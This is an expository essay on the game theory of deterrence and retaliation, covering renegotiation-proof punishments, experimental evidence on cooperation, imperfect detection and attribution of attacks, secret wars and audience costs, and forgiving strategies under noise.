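Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, objected that players may agree to cancel a punishment that hurts them both. In the example with two rounds of mutual attack, each player expects a total of 26.2 when the punishment begins, but would expect 30 if they agreed to forget the breach. The offender therefore has reason to propose this, and the victim has reason to accept. An offender who foresees the agreement expects to go unpunished, so the threat no longer deters.

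Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a course of play that is worse for both players than one it prescribes in other circumstances. Grim fails this test because permanent hostility is worse for both players than the peace it is meant to sustain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can pass the test if the offender makes amends by holding back for one round while the victim attacks, after which both return to restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the offender expects 27 from submitting. Resisting would earn 1 at once and restart the punishment, for a total of 25.3. The victim expects 32 from the punishment, compared with 30 from forgiving immediately, so it would reject an offer to skip the punishment.

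The table compares the responses at this discount factor. The offender's total starts in the round of the breach, and the victim's starts in the next round. Unbroken peace is worth 30 to each from either round.

| Response to a breach | Offender's total | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive every breach, with the offender attacking every round | 50 | 0 |
| Forgive one breach that the offender does not repeat | 32 | 30 |
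| Permanent hostility (Grim) | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds of mutual attack | 28.6 | 26.2 |
| One round of amends | 29.3 | 32 |

Every response that includes retaliation makes the breach unprofitable, but only amends leave the victim better off than forgiveness would. Van Damme (1986) proved in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that patient players can support any outcome the folk theorem allows in this game with punishments that always benefit the punisher. The one-round version of these punishments needs a discount factor of at least two-thirds. According to Farrell and Maskin, though, van Damme's later published work showed that mutual cooperation can survive renegotiation at every discount factor at which it is an equilibrium.

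Outside the model, an offender might make amends by compensating the other side or by leaving a single reprisal unanswered. A reprisal ends the matter only if both sides understand it that way. If the offender treats it as a new provocation, the two sides return to the alternating retaliation that tit-for-tat produces.

Some games offer no such punishment. When two firms compete on price, a firm that is supposed to suffer can usually undercut the firm that is supposed to benefit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that such firms can sustain full collusion when they can renegotiate only if each gets almost a third of the profits. In a version of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing, players who can renegotiate can do no better than the payoffs of a single play. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definitions suit games with more than two players, where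 some players might strike a new deal without the rest.

*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs and repaired the proof with slightly stronger conditions. The error doesn't affect the result for the prisoner's dilemma, which van Damme proved directly.

People might not actually agree to call off a punishment. Farrell and Maskin discuss a model by Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. A player who accepts an offer to forget a breach therefore risks being tricked, because the other can pretend to agree, attack, and then escape punishment by insisting on the original agreement. In that setting, mutual suspicion may keep a threat credible even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it.

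### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create a game without a known end by letting chance decide after each round whether another follows. If the probability of another round is 0.75, a participant who wants to maximise expected earnings should behave like a player with a discount factor of 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants in 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Partners stayed together throughout a game and could see each other's past moves.

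The chance of further rounds affected cooperation more once participants had some practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that the cooperation rate in the opening round of the first game was 49 per cent when the continuation probability was 0.105 and 62 per cent when it was 0.895. By the fifteenth game, the rates were 20 and 81 per cent. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one game under each set of conditions, found weak effects.

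Whether cooperation could be an equilibrium also helped somewhat to predict behaviour. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it could not. Cooperation varied widely even when it could be an equilibrium. In one such experiment, where being exploited was exceptionally costly, very few people cooperated.

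The threshold of 0.5 leaves out this risk because it assumes a player knows the other will start by holding back, so the victim's payoff of 0 never enters the calculation. Suppose instead that the other player might either follow Grim or always attack. At a discount factor of 0.9, following Grim is the better choice if the chance of meeting another Grim player is above 6 per cent. The chance has to be above 20 per cent at a discount factor of 0.75, and above 50 per cent at 0.6. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when it is the better choice against a player equally likely to follow Grim or always attack. For these payoffs, that requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. If a restrained victim lost 3 instead of getting 0, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.5, but cooperation would be risk-dominant only at a discount factor of 0.75 or more.

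Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game played once. When it was risk-dominant, they cooperated in the first round of the seventh repeated game 56 per cent of the time on average. Cooperation became common only when cooperating was a good choice even for a player who was quite pessimistic about whether the other would cooperate. Reducing the harm from a first breach may therefore help restraint even if it leaves the equilibrium condition unchanged.

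Participants did punish breaches. Always attacking, Grim and tit-for-tat together accounted for at least 70 per cent of play in 11 of the 17 treatments where researchers had estimated participants' strategies or asked for them. Unconditional cooperation made up 8 per cent or less in all but one of them. Tit-for-tat's popularity is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a patient victim should not carry out its threat. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, suggest that some of the play attributed to tit-for-tat may have been a different strategy. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which chance sometimes altered people's moves, and found that a similar strategy called Payback, which can be part of an equilibrium, accounted for most of the play previously attributed to tit-for-tat.

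The survey found no reliable link between cooperation and altruism, patience or attitudes to risk in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. People seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to earn more by doing so. This gives some support to a theory based on self-interest, but a breach in these games cost somebody only a small sum of money, and the players faced no pressure from voters to take revenge.

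### When the future no longer deters

A known last round removes the threat of later punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, backward induction predicts that both players will attack in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing then deters an attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In practice, people often cooperate for a while and stop near the end. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in the last round of games with a known ending always fell close to zero, while games with a random ending showed no similar drop.

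Economists have explained the early cooperation by players' uncertainty about their opponents. If there is a small chance that the other player would retaliate even at a loss, a calculating player may gain by imitating that type until late in the game. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this explanation does not single out cooperation, because a theorist can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing the right kind of irrationality.

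A fixed ending undermines restraint less in chicken, which has two equilibria in a single play. The players can agree to take turns giving way in the last two rounds, so that each gets 5 in one round and 1 in the other. A player who breached the peace earlier must instead give way in both rounds and gets 1 each time. This loss of 4, before discounting, is larger than the gain of 2 from a breach, so restraint can last until those final rounds.

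Even very patient players may attack if doing so can win a large prize and end the game. At a discount factor of 0.9, continued mutual restraint is worth 30, so a player will attack if a single attack can win more than that and leave the victim unable to respond. If the prize is worth 100 and failure leads to permanent hostility, worth 14 to the attacker, a player will attack when the chance of success is above about 19 per cent. Expecting someone else to end the game also weakens restraint. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 who sees only an even chance of another round should act as if the factor were 0.475, which is below the threshold.

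Impatient leaders create the same difficulty inside a lasting rivalry. A leader who discounts the next round at 0.9, has an even chance of still being in office, and doesn't care what happens afterwards has an effective discount factor of 0.45. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) studied the extreme case of players who care only about the current round and so always choose their best reply in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply is to attack. The other side's patience doesn't help, because permanent hostility is already the harshest punishment the game allows.

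## How costly and how visible a breach must be

The thresholds so far assume that the victim sees every breach at once and knows who committed it. Many breaches are easier to hide. A cartel member can offer secret discounts, a state can build a forbidden weapon underground, and an AI company can train a model that it promised to delay. The victim may not suffer losses that reveal the breach until much later.

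### Detection, delay and fines

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a breach gains the attacker 2, and permanent hostility then costs it 2 in every later round. Suppose the victim notices a breach with probability q, and an unnoticed breach has no consequences. Restraint is then worthwhile if

gain from the breach ≤ q × d/(1 − d) × loss per later round.

With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent hostility reduces the attacker's discounted future payoff by 18, so q must be at least 2/18, or about 0.11. The more an attacker gains from a lone attack, the more likely detection must be. If the attack yielded 8 instead of 5, the gain would rise from 2 to 5 and q would have to be at least 0.28.

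An 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter an attack only because the punishment never ends. If the punishment is just two rounds of mutual attack, in which the attacker loses 3.4, the chance of discovery must be above about 58 per cent. Players who want milder punishments therefore need better detection.

Now suppose the victim always finds out but responds only after m rounds. An attacker who expects permanent hostility anyway has no reason to stop in the meantime, so it gains 2 in each of those rounds. These gains are no larger than the later losses if

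dᵐ ≥ 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a delay of six rounds and 0.48 for seven, so restraint survives the first delay but not the second. If the attacker could strike only once, a response up to 21 rounds later would still deter the strike.

Uncertainty about when a breach will be discovered helps the victim. An attacker who faces a one-in-nine chance of discovery each round, and continues until caught, lasts nine rounds on average but only breaks even. An attacker who knows that it has seven rounds comes out ahead. The chance of early discovery matters more than the chance of late discovery because the attacker discounts distant losses. Inspections at unpredictable times can therefore deter breaches that scheduled inspections would not, even if they take longer on average to discover a breach.

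A fine makes both conditions easier to meet. The table assumes that the offender pays the fine when the response begins and also faces permanent hostility.

| Fine | Lowest sufficient chance of detection | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 per cent | 6 rounds |
| 10 | 7.4 per cent | 8 rounds |
| 20 | 5.6 per cent | 10 rounds |

A fine of 20 would leave the offender exactly as badly off as permanent hostility, so it could replace the hostility. The victim would then not have to retaliate, and both sides would keep the benefits of peace. The fine can be collected only if the offender has deposited the money beforehand, as with a bond, or a third party is strong enough to force payment.

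### Why restraint may require punishing the innocent

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but can't see its rivals'. It sees only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand, so a low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or only that demand fell.

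The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise their output to the level they would choose without an agreement, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then return to restraint. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. For restraint to be an equilibrium, these two effects must balance at the agreed output.

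In that equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by limiting its output alone.

The prisoner's dilemma can show what this costs. Suppose an alarm that both players can see goes off with probability 0.5 after a breach and 0.05 after a peaceful round. After an alarm, both attack for a fixed number of rounds. If L is what a player loses when the punishment starts, restraint requires

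2 ≤ d × (0.5 − 0.05) × L.

As in Myerson's account of deterrence, restraint depends on how much a breach raises the probability of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, L must be at least 4.9. Three rounds of mutual attack fall just short of this, but four are enough. With four rounds, restraint is worth 27.3 to each player instead of 30, because the players spend a sixth of their time fighting over false alarms. Permanent hostility after the first alarm would also prevent breaches but reduce the value to 23.8. If the players never acted on an alarm, both would attack from the beginning and get 10.

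Green and Porter thought their model suited the American rail freight industry of the 1880s. Porter's estimates for the railway cartel implied roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. Economists had usually taken price wars as evidence that a cartel was collapsing, but in the model they help keep it together. The price record is consistent with this interpretation but does not prove that no railway cheated. Green and Porter described their assumptions as quite restrictive.

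One of those assumptions is that every firm sees the same price. If only one player saw the alarm, the other would regard the punishment as an unprovoked attack. Farrell and Maskin's objection to mutual punishments is especially strong here, because both players know that nobody cheated and both would be better off if they agreed to ignore the alarm.

### Attacks with several possible authors

A price war hurts every firm in the market. The victim of a cyberattack usually wants to hit only the attacker, but may not know who that is. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers. The defender can miss an attack, detect one that did not happen, or blame the wrong attacker.

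Victims of cyber intrusions have failed to recognize an attack, mistaken a test for an attack, and blamed the wrong attacker. Iran spent more than a year attributing the damage from the Stuxnet computer worm to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. In 1998, the United States at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

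The defender in the model gains by retaliating against the guilty party but loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who is guilty. For example, if the loss is three times the gain, it needs to be at least 75 per cent sure.

Because of this requirement, one aggressor emboldens others, even if they never communicate. Suppose two suspects, A and B, attack equally often. After an attack, the defender finds evidence that is four times as likely to appear if B was responsible. It is then 80 per cent sure of B's guilt and retaliates. If A starts to attack twice as often, the same evidence makes the defender only 67 per cent sure, and B escapes retaliation. B now has less to fear from attacking more often, and if it does so, A looks less guilty in turn.

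Baliga and colleagues conclude that a country cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. If the United States concentrated on China and Russia, other attackers would attack more often, which would make China and Russia less suspect when an attack occurred.

An attacker can also plant misleading evidence. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best adversaries to impersonate are those that attack often and are easy to identify, because evidence against them is more convincing. In an earlier draft, Baliga and colleagues (2018) also considered a provocateur who benefits when the defender hits someone else. Adding this provocateur strengthened their results when there were two possible attackers, but the effects were harder to predict with three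 or more.

### When better information backfires

Better information does not always strengthen deterrence in the model, even if it is free.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always identifies the author of the new ones | Strengthens |
| It has fewer false alarms | Strengthens |
| It detects more attacks and identifies authors as accurately as before | Strengthens |
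| It no longer notices some attacks that it could not have attributed with confidence | Strengthens |
| It detects more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can weaken |
| It becomes more certain about some attacks that it would have answered anyway | Can weaken |

Detecting more attacks without identifying the attacker can do harm because the new cases make previously clear evidence ambiguous. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. One kind of alarm can only mean a Saudi attack, while the other usually means an Israeli one, and Iran retaliates after both. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half.

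Iran then becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones set off the alarm that used to indicate a Saudi attack. If both countries attacked as often as before, the probability that Israel was responsible for that alarm would be only 62 per cent, so Iran would not retaliate against either country. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks set off the other alarm, and as they become more common, that alarm becomes weaker evidence against Israel. Iran stops retaliating after that alarm too, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

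More certainty can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States cannot be sure whether a suspicious signal from North Korean servers is a real attack or a false alarm. North Korea attacks 25 per cent of the time, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. When they don't, it is more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33 per cent.

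A defender that could commit in advance would avoid some of this trouble. It would promise to retaliate more often after some kinds of evidence than it would choose to at the time, and every attacker would attack less. But if real attacks are rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, so the best commitment may include more restraint after ambiguous signals than the defender would otherwise have shown. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a version of the argument for policymakers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not.

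In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Investigators traced the intrusions to internet addresses in China, but other attackers could have been using those addresses. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

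The model is less useful for deciding how hard to retaliate, because its attackers cannot hit back. It implies that a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it, since an uncertain defender may use the milder weapon in place of the harsher one. Much of the case for limited retaliation depends on how the other side responds, so this result is a weak argument against it.

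### The price of publicity

Publicity makes a breach easier to punish, because allies, courts and customers can help only if they know about it. It also makes the breach harder for the victim's leader to ignore. At a discount factor of 0.9, a patient victim playing tit-for-tat gets a payoff 3.7 higher from letting a single breach pass than from retaliating. If the leader would lose more than that with voters by letting it pass, the leader would retaliate, and the threat would become credible. But if a breach happened anyway, perhaps by mistake, and leaders on both sides faced the same pressure, neither would be willing to stop retaliating.

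The political scientist Austin Carson argues that hostile governments sometimes conceal each other's breaches to escape this pressure. His main example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years. According to Arbitter's 2020 review of Carson's book *Secret Wars* in Small Wars Journal, declassified documents show that American officials knew about the Soviet pilots and helped keep the secret. Lawfare reports that the United States kept the secret for about half a century, until it declassified a series of intelligence documents.

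Carson (2015), in *Facing Off and Saving Face*, calls this arrangement a "backstage", a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. There, both sides can exceed the accepted limits of a war without creating public pressure to go further. He describes their silence as tacit collusion, since neither government asked the other to keep quiet. As H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains the theory, secrecy hides the intervention from hawks in the public on both sides and can also signal to the opposing government that the intervention will remain limited.

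The evidence shows what the two governments did more clearly than what they understood. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* reports that Stalin was afraid of giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. He ordered Soviet advisers to leave North Korean divisions so that the enemy could not capture them. This supports Carson's view that fear of escalation lay behind the secrecy. But the article also says Stalin probably believed he could keep the aircrews secret. If so, he was trying to deceive the American government as well as the public, and the collusion began only when the Americans found out and said nothing.

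Silence also weakened deterrence. The Soviet Union could take part in the air war without facing public condemnation or the penalties other countries might have imposed if they had known. American leaders accepted this to reduce the risk of a much larger war. A government facing a less dangerous opponent would have less reason to do the same.

### How much do voters punish restraint?

Carson's argument depends on publics pushing their leaders towards escalation. Research on audience costs offers some evidence on whether they do. Audience costs are what a leader loses with voters, allies or investors by acting against a position taken in public.

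In an experiment that the political scientist Michael Tomz published in 2007, about 1,100 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out but did not do so. Disapproval of the president's conduct was 33 per cent among those who read the first version and 49 per cent among those who read the second, so breaking the threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points.

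The result suggests that people disapprove more of a leader's restraint when it follows a public threat. But most of the disapproval was present even when the president had made no threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that such experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency, because some respondents object to the threat itself.

In a 2015 survey experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues, a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it lost support, though less than a president who threatened to intervene and backed out. Domestic opinion can therefore hold a leader to a public promise of restraint, but less firmly than to a threat, which agrees with Myerson's view.

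None of these experiments directly measured the penalty for leaving an attack on one's own country unanswered. In Tomz's story the victim was a foreign country, and anger after an attack like the one on Mumbai could be much stronger. Survey answers also may not predict votes. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked at about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them. Even if leaders overestimate public anger, they may still act on their fear of it.

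### Who needs to know, and how soon

Whoever must respond to a breach needs to know that it happened and who was responsible. In the numerical example, an attacker who continues undisturbed for more than six rounds comes out ahead, so the response has to begin within six rounds. If a third party imposes the penalty, it needs the same evidence as the victim. More sensors help little without a way to identify the attacker, and may make matters worse.

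Potential offenders need to know how likely they are to be caught. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers understand the defender's capabilities. A country that keeps its detection methods completely secret may catch offenders but cannot deter them. But revealing too much helps offenders avoid detection. A country can publish its general record of detecting breaches without explaining how it detected them.

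Both sides also have to know when a punishment begins and ends, or they may mistake it for a new attack. They can share this information through a shared inspector or a private channel, without telling the public at the same time.

The public has a stronger claim to learn of a breach eventually than to learn of it immediately. An early announcement may force a leader to retaliate before anyone has established who was responsible. Permanent secrecy protects the offender from penalties that other parties would impose, and lets the victim's government hide its own failures. As a compromise, the victim can confront the offender privately and set a date for publishing the evidence. This gives the offender time to stop and make amends, and if it refuses, others can join in the punishment once the evidence is published. If the breach is still going on, the date must be early enough that the offender's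 losses after publication outweigh what it gains by continuing until then.

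## When the provocation may be a mistake

A victim can know who attacked and still not know whether the attack was intended. Game theorists call unintended and misperceived attacks noise. In an error of execution, a player attacks without meaning to, as when a soldier fires without orders. In an error of perception, a player sees an attack when the other side held back, as when a radar operator takes an airliner for a bomber. In both cases, retaliation may start a conflict that neither side wanted.

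### How one misreading becomes a feud

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and each misreads one move.

| Round | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | Both start peacefully |
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back | B mistakes A's restraint for an attack |
| 3 | Holds back | Attacks | B retaliates for the attack it thinks it saw |
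| 4 | Attacks | Holds back | A retaliates, while B copies A's restraint |
| 5 | Holds back | Attacks | They swap roles |
| 6 | Attacks | Holds back | A mistakes B's restraint for an attack |
| 7 | Attacks | Attacks | Both retaliate |
| 8 | Attacks | Attacks | The hostility continues until another error |

The second error could also have ended the feud if B had mistaken A's attack in round 6 for restraint, because both would then have held back in round 7. When the players are equally prone to error, a second mistake is as likely to bring lasting hostility as peace. Over a long game they spend about a quarter of the rounds at peace, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual attack. Each averages 2.25 a round instead of 3, no better than if they both chose their moves by tossing coins.

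Making errors rarer does not improve this long-run average, because it delays both the start of a feud and the error that might end it. If each player misreads 1 per cent of moves, peace lasts about 50 rounds on average, and so does the alternating retaliation that follows.

### Three ways to stop the feud

Generous tit-for-tat answers restraint with restraint and forgives each attack with probability g. An opponent who attacks once and then returns to restraint gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the victim retaliates. The attack brings no net gain if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. An opponent who attacks in every round averages 1 + 4g, which is no better than peace if g is at most 1/2. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore 1/3, the smaller limit. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses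 the same rate for these payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.26 because the retaliation comes later than the gain.

If each player misreads 1 per cent of moves, two generous players with g at 1/3 hold back 98 per cent of the time and average 2.98 a round. With g at 1/10, they hold back 92 per cent of the time and average 2.92. A player who is unsure of the opponent's payoffs can therefore set g well below the limit and keep most of the benefit. However, generosity does not make the threat to retaliate fully credible, because below the limit a victim facing another generous player would do better to forgive every time.

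Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of each player's standing. A player loses good standing by attacking without provocation and recovers it by holding back. A player in good standing keeps it when attacking a player in bad standing. The contrite player attacks only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. If A attacks by mistake, A makes the one round of amends described earlier by holding back in the next round while B retaliates. Both then return to peace.

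The rule works only if both sides agree about who is in the wrong. Suppose A holds back but B sees an attack. B retaliates and believes it is still in good standing, while A sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates. B regards that as a new offence, and the two keep alternating retaliation as in tit-for-tat. *The Logic of Contrition* therefore concludes that the rule corrects errors of execution but not errors of perception. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) classes standing as public information, which a shared inspector could supply in practice.

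A victim can also follow a rule called tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two attacks in a row. A single error then triggers no retaliation, and if errors occur in 1 per cent of rounds, two in a row occur in about one round in 10,000. But an opponent who attacks every second round never triggers retaliation either. Its average payoff is 4 a round, instead of the 3 it would get by never attacking, while its victim averages 1.5. The victim could close this loophole by counting attacks over a longer period.

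| Rule | What the player must observe | Retaliation after one error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, forgiving 1/3 | The other's last move | Two attacks on average | Any opponent profits if the rate is too high |
| Contrite | Both players' standing | One attack | An offender can dispute who started it |
| Wait for a second breach | The other's last two moves | None | An opponent can attack every second round |

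### Computer tournaments with errors

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second tournament's original code. According to *A new preprint* (2025), a summary by one of the paper's authors, tit-for-tat came first again, and another strategy did unexpectedly badly.

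Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added errors of execution. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), they tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and a strategy called Pavlov against all 63 programs from the second tournament, with an error rate of 1 per cent. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against opponents that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat was better against those that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation.

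Pavlov, a strategy that holds back if both players made the same move in the previous round and attacks otherwise, did poorly. Two Pavlov players recover from an error after one round of mutual attack, but against an opponent who always attacks, Pavlov holds back every second round.

How well contrition works depends on the kind of error in the test. In Wu and Axelrod's work, errors changed the moves themselves, so both players could agree on what had happened. The contrite strategy would have done much worse if players had misperceived each other's moves.

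A more ambitious approach is to estimate which attacks are errors. A program called DBS models its opponent's habits to distinguish an accidental departure from a real change in behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a tournament with a 5 per cent error rate in which DBS ranked first. The method works best against predictable opponents, so a player who wants others to forgive its accidents has some reason to behave predictably.

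### What people do when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied 384 participants at Harvard. In each round a participant could pay 2 points to give the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The chance of another round was 7/8. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own moves, but they couldn't tell whether the other player's refusal to pay was intended.

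The lenient strategies in the table let at least one attack pass before retaliating. The earnings are each strategy's expected points per game against the mixture of strategies that participants used.

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Participants using lenient strategies | 18% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Earnings: always attack | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
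| Earnings: Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Earnings: tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Earnings: tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

At the three higher ratios, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the highest-earning strategy that participants used was always lenient. Errors seem to have caused the leniency. At a ratio of 4, participants let a first attack pass 42 per cent of the time when there were no errors, 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with a rate of 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first attack was an error. How much participants gave in a separate test of generosity did not predict who would be lenient, so Fudenberg and colleagues think the motive was strategic.

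The results are stronger evidence against permanent hostility than against tit-for-tat. At a ratio of 4, Grim earned 19 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats, but tit-for-tat earned only 2 per cent less. Games lasted about eight rounds, which left little time for long feuds, and many partners were lenient enough to end them.

Lenient strategies could also be exploited. At ratios of 2.5 and 4, a player who attacked first and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, but participants did not discover this. One lenient rule, which turns permanently hostile after two consecutive rounds with an attack, does better in theory. At a ratio of 4, it is an equilibrium only because errors occur. A player could otherwise attack once safely, but errors create the risk that an accidental attack in the next round will end the peace.

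Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications.

### When punishment costs the punisher

Participants in that experiment punished by refusing to pay, which also saved them money. *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) gave players of a repeated game a third choice, which was to pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to use it.

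The last finding is a correlation, and it may reflect the fact that players who met hostile partners had more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway. The effect of punishment on earnings also depends on the length of the game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported in 2008 that punishment raised average earnings in groups that played for 50 rounds, because cooperation became established and people seldom had to punish. The option to punish may not always increase cooperation, either. When Jia-Jia Wu and colleagues ran similar two-player games with students in Beijing in 2009, it left cooperation unchanged or reduced it.

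In 2012, Ambrus and Greiner tested costly punishment in groups with accurate and inaccurate records of members' contributions. When the records were accurate, harsher punishments led to higher average earnings. When they were sometimes wrong, an ordinary punishment option reduced earnings even in a long game, and a severe one left earnings about the same as with no punishment. In 2018, Xuelong Li and colleagues found that costly punishment also reduced the benefits people got from playing with fixed neighbours. The case against punishment is therefore strongest where innocent people are likely to be punished, and weaker in long relationships with accurate records.

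### How an accidental war can destroy trust

A victim that does not retaliate may still think worse of the other side. *War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2012) models this with two ethnic groups whose members meet to trade in a version of the stag hunt. One group can start a war, which destroys trade for that period. The other group takes the war as a sign that the aggressor is unlikely to cooperate, and passes this belief on to the next generation.

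One accident can have permanent effects. Suppose a group thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its neighbour is trustworthy. A trustworthy neighbour starts a war in 5 per cent of periods, by accident, and an untrustworthy one in 25 per cent. After one war, the group's estimate falls to 32 per cent. This is just below the one-in-three threshold in the stag hunt used earlier, so trade stops.

Now that trade has stopped, a trustworthy neighbour has no trade to lose by fighting. If it starts wars as often as an untrustworthy one would, peaceful years are no longer evidence of good intentions, and the group's estimate stays at 32 per cent. Rohner and colleagues call this a war trap. If peace were still evidence of good intentions, a single peaceful period would raise the estimate to 37 per cent and trade could resume.

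Rohner and colleagues' data on 174 countries from 1949 to 2008 fit the prediction that wars recur. A civil conflict in one five-year period raised the probability of conflict in the next by 36 percentage points, or by 30 after controlling for income, democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors. Countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had less conflict later. But they do not claim that low trust caused the wars, and their data do not distinguish accidental wars from deliberate ones.

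Whether the damage is permanent depends on what people can learn. If groups can change, or traders can learn privately about the other side, the model can also produce cycles in which peace returns. In a related model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, hostility eventually becomes so common that it is no longer evidence of the other side's nature, and one group tries cooperating again. Rohner and colleagues conclude that peacekeeping forces alone have no lasting effect, and that keeping the groups apart can even do harm by preventing trade that might rebuild their trust.

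### The U-2 over Cuba

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States would promptly bomb the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided instead to wait, continue the reconnaissance flights, and respond if the planes came under fire again. That evening his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador of this. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his nuclear missiles from Cuba, so nobody found out whether a second attack would have brought the threatened response.

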